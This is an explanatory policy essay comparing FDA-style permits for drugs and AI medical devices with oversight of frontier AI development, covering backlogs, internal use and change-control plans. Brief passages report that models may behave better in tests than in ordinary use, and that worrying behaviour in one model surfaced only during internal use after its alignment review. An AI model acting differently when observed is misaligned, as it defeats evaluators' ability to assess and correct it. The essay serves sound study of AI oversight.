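# Differences between permit-based regulatory review and oversight of AI development

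## Permits, review backlogs and the stages of building an AI model

Under permit-based review, an activity is illegal until a regulator has examined and approved it. Governments apply this kind of review to new medicines, many medical devices, dams and nuclear reactors, among other things. The companies and laboratories that train AI models mostly work under other kinds of oversight: their own safety policies, legal reporting duties, and tests by outsiders.

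Proposals to require permits for AI became prominent in 2023. That year Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, urged the US Senate to create an agency to license advanced AI systems (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, 2023). *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how such a scheme might work, lists similar calls from Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, and from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Several proposals were modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

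When an agency must approve every drug and cannot keep up, drugs wait and the industry slows. This suggests that if people must review what AI developers do, the supply of competent reviewers would limit the pace of AI. Whether that follows depends on what a permit is and what it would hold back.

### What makes something a permit

Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. Their definition has six elements: a statute must confer the power, explicitly or implicitly; an administrative agency must hold it; the agency must have discretion; courts must be able to review the decision; the decision must affirmatively grant permission; and the statute must otherwise forbid the act. The document doesn't have to be called a permit. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies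 work, counts certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licenses along with permits.

By this definition a company's own sign-off procedure is not a permit, however strict, because no statute forbids the company to skip it.

Permits also differ in what happens when the agency does nothing. Biber and Ruhl separate specific permits, where an activity is "prohibited until permitted", from general permits, where it is "permitted until prohibited". Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance. Some general permits require a firm to send a notice of intent, after which it may start work unless the agency steps in, so a slow agency delays nobody. Under a specific permit, the firm must wait for the agency's approval, and a queue can form. Biber and Ruhl think case-by-case review is justified despite its burdens where the possible harms or benefits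 are large. They also warn that permits favor established firms, which have already learned the process and can spread its fixed costs.

Drug regulation requires firms to run tests as well as obtain a permit. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination "approval regulation". The regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next activity, such as selling the product. Because the firm needs approval, it has reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to test in the way the regulator prefers.

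### Reports, audits and lawsuits

A duty to report leaves the decision with the firm. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, which gives information to the public, from registration, which gives it to the government. Registration comes close to a permit when the law bans the use of unregistered models, but the regulator may only have to receive a form. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), the full article behind their brief, classes government review under registration as "limited". Of the four schemes it compares, only licensing requires full government review before a product reaches the market.

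An audit checks whether a system or a company meets a law or standard. It can take place before or after release, and work normally continues during it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a type of audit that can stop work. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, to find out whether anyone understands it. After a failing grade, development of that piece and any release that depends on it would stop until the team fixed the gap in its understanding.

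This resembles a permit when work fails an audit, but most work is never audited because the auditors only take a sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A budget limits how many audits the auditors may conduct in a given period, but they have wide discretion over what to examine. A surge of new research therefore reduces the share of work they audit without making teams wait for permission.

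Under liability, the injured party sues after harm has happened, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make firms careful beforehand. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the damage, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. A firm facing a claim far beyond its assets has less to lose from additional harm, which is one reason to regulate very large risks in advance.

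### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose an office receives 10 applications a month and decides 8. The backlog grows by 2 a month and reaches 24 after a year. If the office takes applications in order of arrival, a new one must then wait three months while the office decides those 24. Firms filed 120 applications during the year and received 96 decisions. If they filed 200 the next year, they would still receive 96 decisions, and fewer approvals than that if the office rejected some applications.

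Delay and the cap on output are separate effects. If the office kept pace with new applications and the wait stayed at three months, the industry would release as many products a year as before, each three months late. The cap reduces the number released each year. In the example, the office never catches up, so the wait also grows, reaching six months after the second year and nine after the third.

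Hiring more reviewers speeds up approvals only until the backlog is gone. If an office receives 10 applications a month and has 24 waiting, it must decide 10 a month to keep the backlog from growing and 12 a month to clear it within a year. After that, extra reviewers have nothing to do, and the pace of approvals depends on how fast companies submit applications, which in approval regulation often depends on testing. Carpenter and Ezell place the main cost of such regimes in the experiments that precede the agency's decision, so a low rate of approvals doesn't prove that the agency has too few reviewers.

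### The inference drawn for AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the argument from its own experience in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published in June 2026. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and in that quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark caution that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They argue that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development", and they report that code review had already become a bottleneck inside the company.

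The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a fifth of the time for a task, and AI cuts the other four fifths to nothing, the task is done five times faster. Better AI coding cannot speed it up further, so any additional gain has to come from faster review.

The reviewers in this account are Anthropic's own staff, though, and a company can change its procedure if it finds its reviewers too slow. Anthropic has introduced an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

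Overloaded reviewers can therefore keep approving work without scrutinizing it, instead of letting a queue build up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, describes how review becomes nominal in this way when the volume of material persistently exceeds what people can read. It proposes limiting what enters review to what reviewers can handle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats the same problem as a gap between the oversight that AI research requires and the oversight that people achieve. Automation can widen this gap because faster progress requires more oversight, while a smaller research staff with less hands-on knowledge can provide less.

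Requiring a permit makes waiting more likely because the firm may not proceed without a decision, although an overworked official can also approve an application without reading it. Government reviewers would be scarce at first. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

### Four requirements

Calculations about permit backlogs carry over to AI only if the permit covers the risky activity. A permit to sell fireworks, for example, does nothing to prevent an explosion in the factory. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace current AI rules to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that a firm finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that legal duties begin when the product enters the market.

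For a review backlog to slow progress, it must also hold back something that developers need for their next product. A drug company waiting for a verdict on one molecule can carry on with the next. But a firm may need each product to build its successor. Suppose each generation takes six months to build and then waits three months for review. If the firm isn't allowed to use the product during the wait, it completes four generations in three years instead of six. If it can use the product internally, a generation still takes six months, and the wait delays only sales.

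Permit review requires the model to stay the same until the decision. If review took three months and the developer released a new version every month, the office would approve a model that had already been replaced three times. The office could require a new application for every change, which would multiply the applications, or let changes through unreviewed, which would leave the permit covering a model nobody uses. It is hard to decide which changes should need a new application. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model) and scaffolding (software that connects a model to tools and tasks) can both alter a model's risks.

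Finally, the regulator must be able to enforce a refusal. It has to find out when someone goes ahead anyway, and there must be a person or organization it can penalize. Carpenter and Ezell think the scale of frontier training could help, because it takes place in large data centers that regulators or computing providers might observe. They think cheaper methods that let small laboratories join in, and countries with looser rules, could make enforcement harder. Their own list of conditions, drawn from the regulation of medicines, is longer and more formal.

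### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. To train one, computers in a data center adjust an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. The result is a set of computer files. Anyone who obtains them and has powerful enough machines can run the model, so a stolen or leaked model can do damage before its developer has offered it to anyone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes this point.

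Developers test models during and after training. Some tests measure abilities, such as finding flaws in software. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted behavior. Carpenter and Ezell note that such exercises tend to cover scenarios people have already imagined, and that a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

Internal use can start long before the public hears of a model. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available only within the organization that developed it, where it does real work. Staff may use versions without the usual refusals, and may let the model change code or launch training runs, including work on its own successors. Experiments can gradually become routine reliance, without a clear date on which internal use began.

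Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model, states that internal use of a first early version began on February 24, 2026, after an alignment review (a check for signs that the model acts against its developer's intentions). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this review took 24 hours and that the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic published the card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, and the model was still not on general sale, according to the online guide *Overview*.

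Release means making a model available to anyone outside its developer, and it takes two main forms. The developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. It can then monitor how people use the model, block some users, or withdraw the model. Alternatively, in an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that others can copy, run and modify the model on their own machines, and it cannot recall those copies.

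Models continue to change after release, whether the developer hosts them or publishes their weights. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can retrain it, give it new tools or change its safeguards while customers keep using the same service. If the weights are open, outsiders can modify the model themselves.

A market-entry gate requires a firm to get legal permission before it sells a product or offers it to the public. For a frontier model, the gate would come after training, most testing and internal use, but before release. Claude Mythos Preview would have had at least six weeks of internal use before reaching it. Later updates would not need permission unless the law required a new decision for each version.

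A legislature could require approval at other stages. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers licensing development to complement licenses for wide deployment. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or for operating a large data center that trains and stores such models. According to Bodkin and colleagues, developers already apply their own approval procedures to large-scale training, internal use and external deployment.

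## Drug approval in the United States

The comparison with the FDA came up again in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. The order would require developers to prove these models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

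The central rule of the drug system, in the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies could start selling most drugs without permission. Later requirements followed scandals, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). In 1938, after a poisonous antibiotic preparation killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to prove a drug's safety before selling it. In 1962 it also required proof that the drug works.

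### Two gates

A company needs no permit to discover a drug, or to make a compound and test it in glassware or on laboratory animals. The federal regulation *Investigational New Drug Application* (eCFR) exempts drugs intended only for such tests from its requirements if companies follow the shipping rules.

The first review takes place before anyone is given the drug. The company sends the FDA an investigational application that describes the drug's composition and manufacture, the results in animals, and a plan for human trials. FDA staff check that the trials would not expose participants to unreasonable risk and that participants will give informed consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trials may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Most trials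 can therefore start without explicit approval, as with the general permits that require only a notice of intent, so slow review does not create a backlog of trials waiting to start.

Trials usually run in three phases, which may overlap. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 people and studies how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people to weigh benefits against risks and determine what information for doctors the label should include. The FDA and the company can agree in writing beforehand on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing has begun, the agency can change that agreement only with the company's written consent or if it identifies a substantial new scientific issue. The agency can also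 terminate the investigational application, and the company must then end every trial under it.

The company must pass a second review before it can sell the drug. It files a marketing application with all its animal and human data and a description of how it makes the drug. According to the FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, the agency has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then examine the evidence and the proposed label, while inspectors visit the factory. The statute gives the agency 180 days after filing to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agree to a longer period. If the agency misses that deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

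Oversight continues after approval. The manufacturer must send periodic safety updates, and doctors can report suspected side effects through a voluntary system, MedWatch. When a serious new risk emerges, the FDA usually adds a warning to the label. Sometimes it restricts the drug's use, and in rare cases the drug leaves the market.

Hassett spoke of release, so his comparison concerned the second gate. The first gate exists because a drug can hurt someone during development, whether or not it is ever sold. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model would be permission to begin internal use.

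### The generic-drug queue of 2012

A generic drug is a copy of one already on the market. Its maker files an abbreviated application and does not have to repeat the original company's expensive clinical trials. Review is therefore a larger part of the path to market than it is for a new medicine, so generics are a good place to look for the effects of a backlog.

The FDA's queue of generic drug applications grew as applications increased faster than staff. From 2003 the agency received nearly 800 generic applications a year, up from an average of 330 in the preceding decade, according to HCPLive's *FDA Approval Process*. The average wait for approval was 16.3 months in 2005 and later reached 26.7 months. By early 2012 it was 31 months, according to testimony by FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg cited in Pharmaceutical Executive. That year Congress passed a law requiring generic manufacturers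 to pay fees to fund faster reviews. When the fee program took effect on October 1, 2012, 2,866 applications were pending, according to FDAnews' *FDA Ahead of Schedule in Reducing Generic Drug Application Backlog*.

Not all of these applications were waiting for a reviewer. PharmTech reported that many were incomplete, or had received rejection letters years earlier and the manufacturer had not withdrawn them. Congress also imposed a one-time charge on the backlog, which came to $17,434 per pending application, according to the FDA's *Backlog Fee* guidance. The agency expected many companies to withdraw old applications rather than pay. Citeline's *Backlog Backfire* reported that the number pending instead rose substantially as the deadline approached.

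In return for the money, the FDA had to review and act on 90 percent of the backlog by September 30, 2017. It was ahead of schedule when FDAnews reported that it had acted on 80 percent. Acting on an application doesn't always mean approving it, because the agency can also send it back with a list of defects. FDAnews reported that of the 5,707 applications submitted before October 2014, including the original backlog, the FDA had approved 1,293 and refused to receive 206, companies had withdrawn 398, and the remaining 3,810 were under some form of review.

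Manufacturers saw little improvement at first. David Gaugh, a senior vice president of their trade association, put the median approval time at 30 months in 2011 and estimated that it would reach 48 months, the slowest ever (*Statement by David Gaugh, Senior Vice President, Sciences and Regulatory Affairs, GPhA*). One reason was that applications kept arriving. In the six months to March 2014, the FDA received 597 applications and approved 196, down from 227 approvals in the same months a year earlier, according to Pharmacy Times' *Will Lagging Generic Approval Rates Increase FDA Backlog?* (2014).

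Part of the rise in reported waits came from how they are measured. An application enters the median only when the FDA approves it, so an agency that starts clearing its oldest applications will report longer waits than one that leaves them pending. According to RAPS's *Generic Drug Backlog at FDA*, Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, made this point to Congress about a widely quoted median of 47 months. By fiscal 2016 the agency was approving 651 generics a year, according to NCPA's *Mixed News on Generic Drug Approvals*.

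The effect on competition was much smaller than the length of the queue suggests. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, found only 23 brand-name drugs that had generic applications pending and no patent or other exclusive right blocking a generic. Only FDA review was keeping cheaper copies of those 23 off the market. The other drugs with pending applications were still protected by a patent or exclusivity period or, presumably, already had another generic on the market. A further 125 brand-name drugs had no generic because nobody had applied to make one, so faster review would not have helped.

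Where the review queue did delay a drug, it severely constrained the drug's maker, because a company cannot profit from an unapproved drug. It may not ship the drug for sale. During clinical trials, it may not test-market a new drug, and it may charge patients only with the FDA's written permission and only for the direct cost of supplying the drug. A company also cannot use a finished drug to invent the next one, as an AI developer can use an unreleased model to develop its successor.

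The delay also did not stop manufacturers from developing more generics. They submitted 992 applications in fiscal 2013, when waits were at a record high. Finished products reached pharmacies later because of the queue, but there is no sign in these figures that it slowed the development of new ones.

### Why a veto produces tests

Carpenter and Ezell explain that the duty to test and the regulator's veto strengthen each other in approval regulation, so the FDA's power does more than hold products back. Because the agency needs particular results to reach a decision, it can specify how companies must obtain them and check that they did.

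Companies test drugs more when the regulator can veto them, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. Suppose a company would launch a drug it thought 60 percent likely to work, but the regulator requires 95 percent. The company would otherwise stop testing at 60 percent, but the veto forces it to pay for more trials or abandon the drug. Companies also have reason to protect their reputation with the agency, since a good one can make future approvals more likely and faster. Even rich companies depend on a stream of approvals because patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones.

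This works for medicines, in Carpenter and Ezell's account, because of six conditions:

- The regulator can identify what it is regulating. For a drug this is the molecule, even more than the company.
- It can identify the companies. Drug development is expensive, and a company must come forward to claim a patent.
- Tests can find and measure the risks. Researchers know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and they have established ways to estimate how often liver damage occurs.
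- The regulator can see whether a company has run a test, since trials need an investigational application and involve hospitals, statisticians and outside scientists.
- It can see whether someone is developing or selling a product. Insurers help here, because they generally pay only for recognized treatments.
- The industry has a manageable number of companies, and doctors and other professionals uphold standards of their own.

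Regulation itself created some of these conditions. For example, trials are easy to observe partly because the law requires companies to register them. If a condition is missing for AI today, that might be only because nobody has legislated for it yet.

### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell group the difficulties under scope, observability and enforceability. Scope concerns what and whom the permit covers. Nobody has a clear measure of how risky a general-purpose model is, and critics find existing legal definitions of high-risk models both too broad and too narrow.

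It is hard to decide which changes to an AI model make it a new model, as it is with AI medical devices, and this affects evidence as well as paperwork. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all received the same molecule or hip implant. If thousands of businesses run differently modified versions of a model, regulators may learn little about the others from an accident with one.

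A drug that fails in development is usually shelved, and few people would want to steal it. An unreleased AI model could be stolen, which is one reason Carpenter and Ezell consider approval during development. Companies also often build products on models that another company trained. They may change a model's risks by adding or removing safeguards, but they lack the original developer's expertise and private information about the model. Carpenter and Ezell expect these companies to be especially hard to oversee when the developer has published the model's weights.

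Observability concerns what the regulator can learn. Drug reviewers work with a fairly well-known list of possible harms and can estimate the probability of each. With frontier AI, even someone who could list the harms might be unable to estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell think the problem is worse, because some harms may not be on anyone's list. They compare AI tests with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

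The regulator also has to find out which tests a developer ran and what the results were. In banking, supervisors receive hundreds or even thousands of indicators about each institution every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. AI developers have no comparable supervisors. Many developers are reluctant to share information about their models, and some of what a regulator would need, such as detailed records of internal tests, may not exist.

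Enforceability is partly an international problem, because looser rules abroad could draw AI laboratories away and a harmful model built in one country can do damage in another. Common international rules therefore matter more for AI than for medicines. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging, because European countries long had weaker standards than the United States but tightened them rather than pulling American standards down.

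Oversight of medicines also has gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies, and had submitted 8 for the agency's review. These studies are due after the drug is on sale, when the FDA has already given up its strongest leverage, the power to withhold approval. The figures are therefore a better argument for requiring essential tests before approval than for having no approval requirement. They are still a bad sign for AI, because models keep changing after release and much of their oversight would happen then, when the regulator has less leverage.

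Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI, writing that nothing in their analysis "should be construed as an impossibility result". They think the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Better tests and experience with lighter rules could reduce both. But drug approval took most of a century to develop, and they concede that gradual learning is a poor plan if the worst harms arrive early and cannot be undone.

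### The case for borrowing from the FDA

AI Now, a research institute that studies the AI industry, argues for learning from the FDA but neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. Its argument begins with the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market. Large technology companies can budget for fines, whereas a drug company without approval loses the whole market for its product. AI Now concludes that pre-market approval is potentially the most powerful stage at which to intervene. In 2024, it observed that AI companies faced no equivalent requirement. Even if they did, the threat of losing the market would matter less to a developer that wanted a model mainly to build its successor.

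AI Now's other main argument is that the FDA's demand for evidence produced knowledge about drugs. Before then, people understood little about the way many drugs worked. Companies did the research because they needed it to sell their drugs, and what they learned spread to doctors, academics and rivals. This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's worry about the state of AI testing, since a permit requirement might lead to better tests. Until it did, though, the regulator would have to approve or refuse models on the evidence available.

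Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, makes a more direct case in the Noema magazine article *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She would require developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before deploying it. Her chief example is thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors in dozens of countries also gave for morning sickness. In 1960 the American application reached Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month on the job. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and rejected the application, despite heavy pressure from the company. The next year, reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe, where the drug ultimately harmed thousands of children.

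Kelsey knew about thalidomide's neurological side effects but had not predicted the birth defects. Because the company carried the burden of proof, she could refuse the drug without knowing what was wrong with it. This is a good answer to the objection that regulators cannot foresee what AI might do. But a drug company knows it can satisfy the agency with trials of a certain size, for a named disease, with results above an agreed threshold. No one can yet specify the equivalent for a model that people will use for tasks as different as homework and hacking. A regulator might have to refuse every frontier model for lack of proof that it is safe, or else approve models based on tests it knew to be incomplete.

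Javorsky also argues that approval can turn a race to the bottom into a race to the top. Before the FDA, a company that paid for careful trials was at a disadvantage against one that didn't. That disadvantage disappeared once every company had to run them. For this to work in AI, all the important competitors, including those abroad, would have to face the same rule. Javorsky accepts that openly available systems would be nearly impossible to regulate, but thinks this objection matters less while only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. This is Carpenter and Ezell's condition about industry structure, and it would no longer hold if training became cheap.

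Javorsky acknowledges the system's drawbacks. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and she attributes part of the decline to regulators having more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Opponents make the same criticism. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, notes that the FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The harm from delaying AI models would depend on how they could have helped people, which is at least as hard to estimate as their dangers.

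AI Now's recommendation is narrower than Javorsky's. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as a system for hiring or diagnosis, where a regulator can check whether the product does what its maker promises. For the general-purpose models underneath, it favors an approach modeled on financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, and asks at a minimum for clear documentation, including of the training data. This avoids having to prove a general-purpose model safe for every use. It also means a frontier model would first need approval only when someone built a regulated product on it, after its developer had trained it, used it internally and released it.

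## AI medical devices: approving software that keeps changing

The FDA already reviews diagnostic software, one kind of narrow AI product that AI Now had in mind. A company generally needs the agency's permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total at over 1,600 the same month. Radiology has the most. Most AI devices came through 510(k) clearance, a streamlined route for devices that resemble one already on the market.

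### When a change needs a new application

Unlike a pill's ingredients, a medical device's software can change every week after approval. The device maker may fix a spelling mistake on a screen without asking the FDA, but it generally has to file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use (the medical purpose the device is sold for). The company first judges whether a change is significant, and the FDA can disagree later.

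Retraining may well be significant, because software trained on new data can give a different answer about the same image. A company that retrained every three months, and treated each retraining as significant, would file 12 extra applications in three years. If 1,000 companies did this, the FDA would receive 4,000 applications a year for products it had already authorized. Companies could file fewer applications by retraining less often, but doctors would then be using software that its maker knew how to improve.

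### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan with its original application, and if the FDA accepts it, the company may later make the changes described in the plan without filing again (the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2024). The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025.

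Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

Chest XRay, a program that marks collapsed lungs, lung nodules and other abnormalities on X-rays, could use a plan for future changes. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported its 510(k) clearance in September. Suppose its maker planned to retrain the nodule detector on images from more brands of X-ray machine. (The plan and its numbers are invented to show the procedure.) The company promises to test each new version on 1,000 X-rays not used for training, 200 of which show a nodule. To pass, a version must find at least 180 of the nodules and raise a false alarm on no more than 80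 of the other 800 images. The company also explains what could go wrong, such as the software improving on new machines but getting worse on old ones, so the test must include images from both.

The first retrained version finds 186 nodules and raises 64 false alarms, so the company can send it to hospitals without contacting the FDA. The next version finds 192 but raises 96 false alarms, so it fails even though it misses fewer nodules. The company must improve it or file a new application. Later the company wants the software to detect broken ribs as well. This also needs a new application, however well the rib detector works, because the plan covers only nodules.

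The FDA in effect approves a test once, and the company applies it to every version. More updates then no longer mean more applications, which removes one cause of a backlog. But the FDA no longer sees the results before patients are exposed to the new version, and it relies on the company to run the test honestly. The totals of 1,500 and 1,600 devices count those with and without a plan together.

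### Why this suits a narrow product

The maker of X-ray software can describe a future version because it knows what that version will be for. It can choose a test because radiologists can usually establish whether an image shows a nodule. It can also estimate the harm from each kind of error. A missed nodule may delay treatment, and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary scan.

The developer of a frontier model can describe how it will train the next version, but it discovers many of that version's abilities only by testing it. The developer therefore can't fully specify the tests or the effects of the training in advance. For example, training that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into computers. A plan that measured only programming errors would allow the release of such a model as an improvement.

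A limited plan could still work for dangers that people already know how to test. A developer might agree to test every version for whether it could help with hacking or making pathogens, and release it without further permission if the scores stayed below agreed limits. If a version scored higher, the developer would have to go back to the regulator. Reviewers could then skip dozens of minor updates and concentrate on the versions that had changed most. The plan would miss any ability that nobody had thought to test. That gap matters much less for X-ray software, because an update won't give it unrelated abilities such as knowledge of chemistry.

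### Devices that use generative AI

The FDA now faces part of this problem itself. As of September 2026, it had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, according to the spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive. Generative AI produces text or images and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Chest XRay is not an exception, because although it derives from a foundation model (a large model that companies can adapt to many tasks), it finds abnormalities rather than producing text or images.

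On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. The paper is not even draft guidance, and *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it proposes no change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

According to the law firm Hall Render (2026), the FDA considers these devices different because users can enter almost anything, one device may perform several subtasks, and similar prompts can produce different outputs. RAPS adds that the limits of a device's intended use may be uncertain. The change control plan depends on those limits.

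The FDA suggests a "competency-based assessment" because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The approach is modeled on how doctors qualify and practice, with exams, supervision and public reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to broad claims of competency and asks for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when a case is urgent. Each task would still have a measurable error rate, but the FDA would have to decide which tasks to test, and would learn little about the rest from good results on those. The comparison with doctors is also weak because a company may replace the model inside a device after its exam, while a doctor remains the same person.

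Many device makers will build on foundation models that they do not control, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the FDA expects some changes to come from the developers of those models. A device maker cannot write a change control plan for decisions that another company has yet to make. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA's position is that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model itself. The agency has asked how device makers could detect and respond to updates to the underlying model. It has also proposed a confidential file that the model's developer could voluntarily use to give the FDA information. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this with the maker of a gel capsule telling the agency what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

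The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. This would suit software that changes, but it would depend on companies keeping their promises after approval, and drug makers have often failed to keep theirs.

Many companies avoid seeking FDA authorization. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. Some companies offer their tools to patients under an exemption. Limbic, for example, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent in an FDA pilot program, and collects data on the results without first obtaining authorization.

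General-purpose chatbots are outside the FDA's control, although nearly a quarter of the language model users in one survey said they had used them for mental health. Whether a product needs a device permit depends on the purpose for which the company sells it, so a chatbot sold for no particular purpose can answer the same medical question as a regulated device without a permit.

### What counts as a new model

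Any permit for frontier models would need its own rule about changes. Drug law can treat the molecule as the regulated product. The obvious equivalent for a model is its weights, but if the weights define the model, only one of the three common kinds of modification produces a new one.

If a permit covered one exact set of weights, a company would need a new application each time it fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights. It would need one whether it fine-tuned the model to answer customers in a friendlier tone, which hardly affects its risks, or to stop refusing dangerous requests, which affects them a great deal.

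Adding tools to a model, or scaffolding (the software wrapped around it), can let it do more without changing its weights. A model that can only produce text can explain how to transfer money, but with access to a browser and a bank account it can make the transfer. Scaffolding might run a hundred copies of a model, divide a long task among them, check their work and retry the parts that fail. The approved model could then complete projects that it could not have finished when the regulator tested it. A rule based on weights would require permission for an update that made the model's tone friendlier, but not for adding tools or scaffolding.

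The permit could instead cover the whole system, including tools and scaffolding, much as the FDA would judge the finished device. But then either every customer who builds a frontier model into a system would need a permit, or the permit would cover only the developer's own version.

The device rule suggests a better test, which is whether a change could significantly affect safety. The friendlier tone would not meet this test, but the bank account and the removal of refusals would. The test could also exempt some newly trained models from separate review. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that such a model might not need to count as new if it closely resembles an existing one, for instance in its design and training data. They leave open how far new techniques could make models resistant to harmful modification, which would reduce the number of changes that could significantly affect safety.

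Someone has to evaluate a change before anyone knows whether it is significant. For medical devices, the company does this, guided by the device's fixed purpose and a short list of likely errors. A frontier AI developer would have to make the same judgment without either, and would have a commercial reason to decide that no application was necessary. A regulator could require a standard set of tests after every fine-tuning run, new tool or change of scaffolding above a certain size. The developer would then do far more testing, but the regulator would only have to review changes that affected the test results.

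### Releases and waiting times

New frontier models also arrive quickly. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. In mid-January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the best result on the measure Cotra was using to forecast progress. By April 7, less than three months later, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

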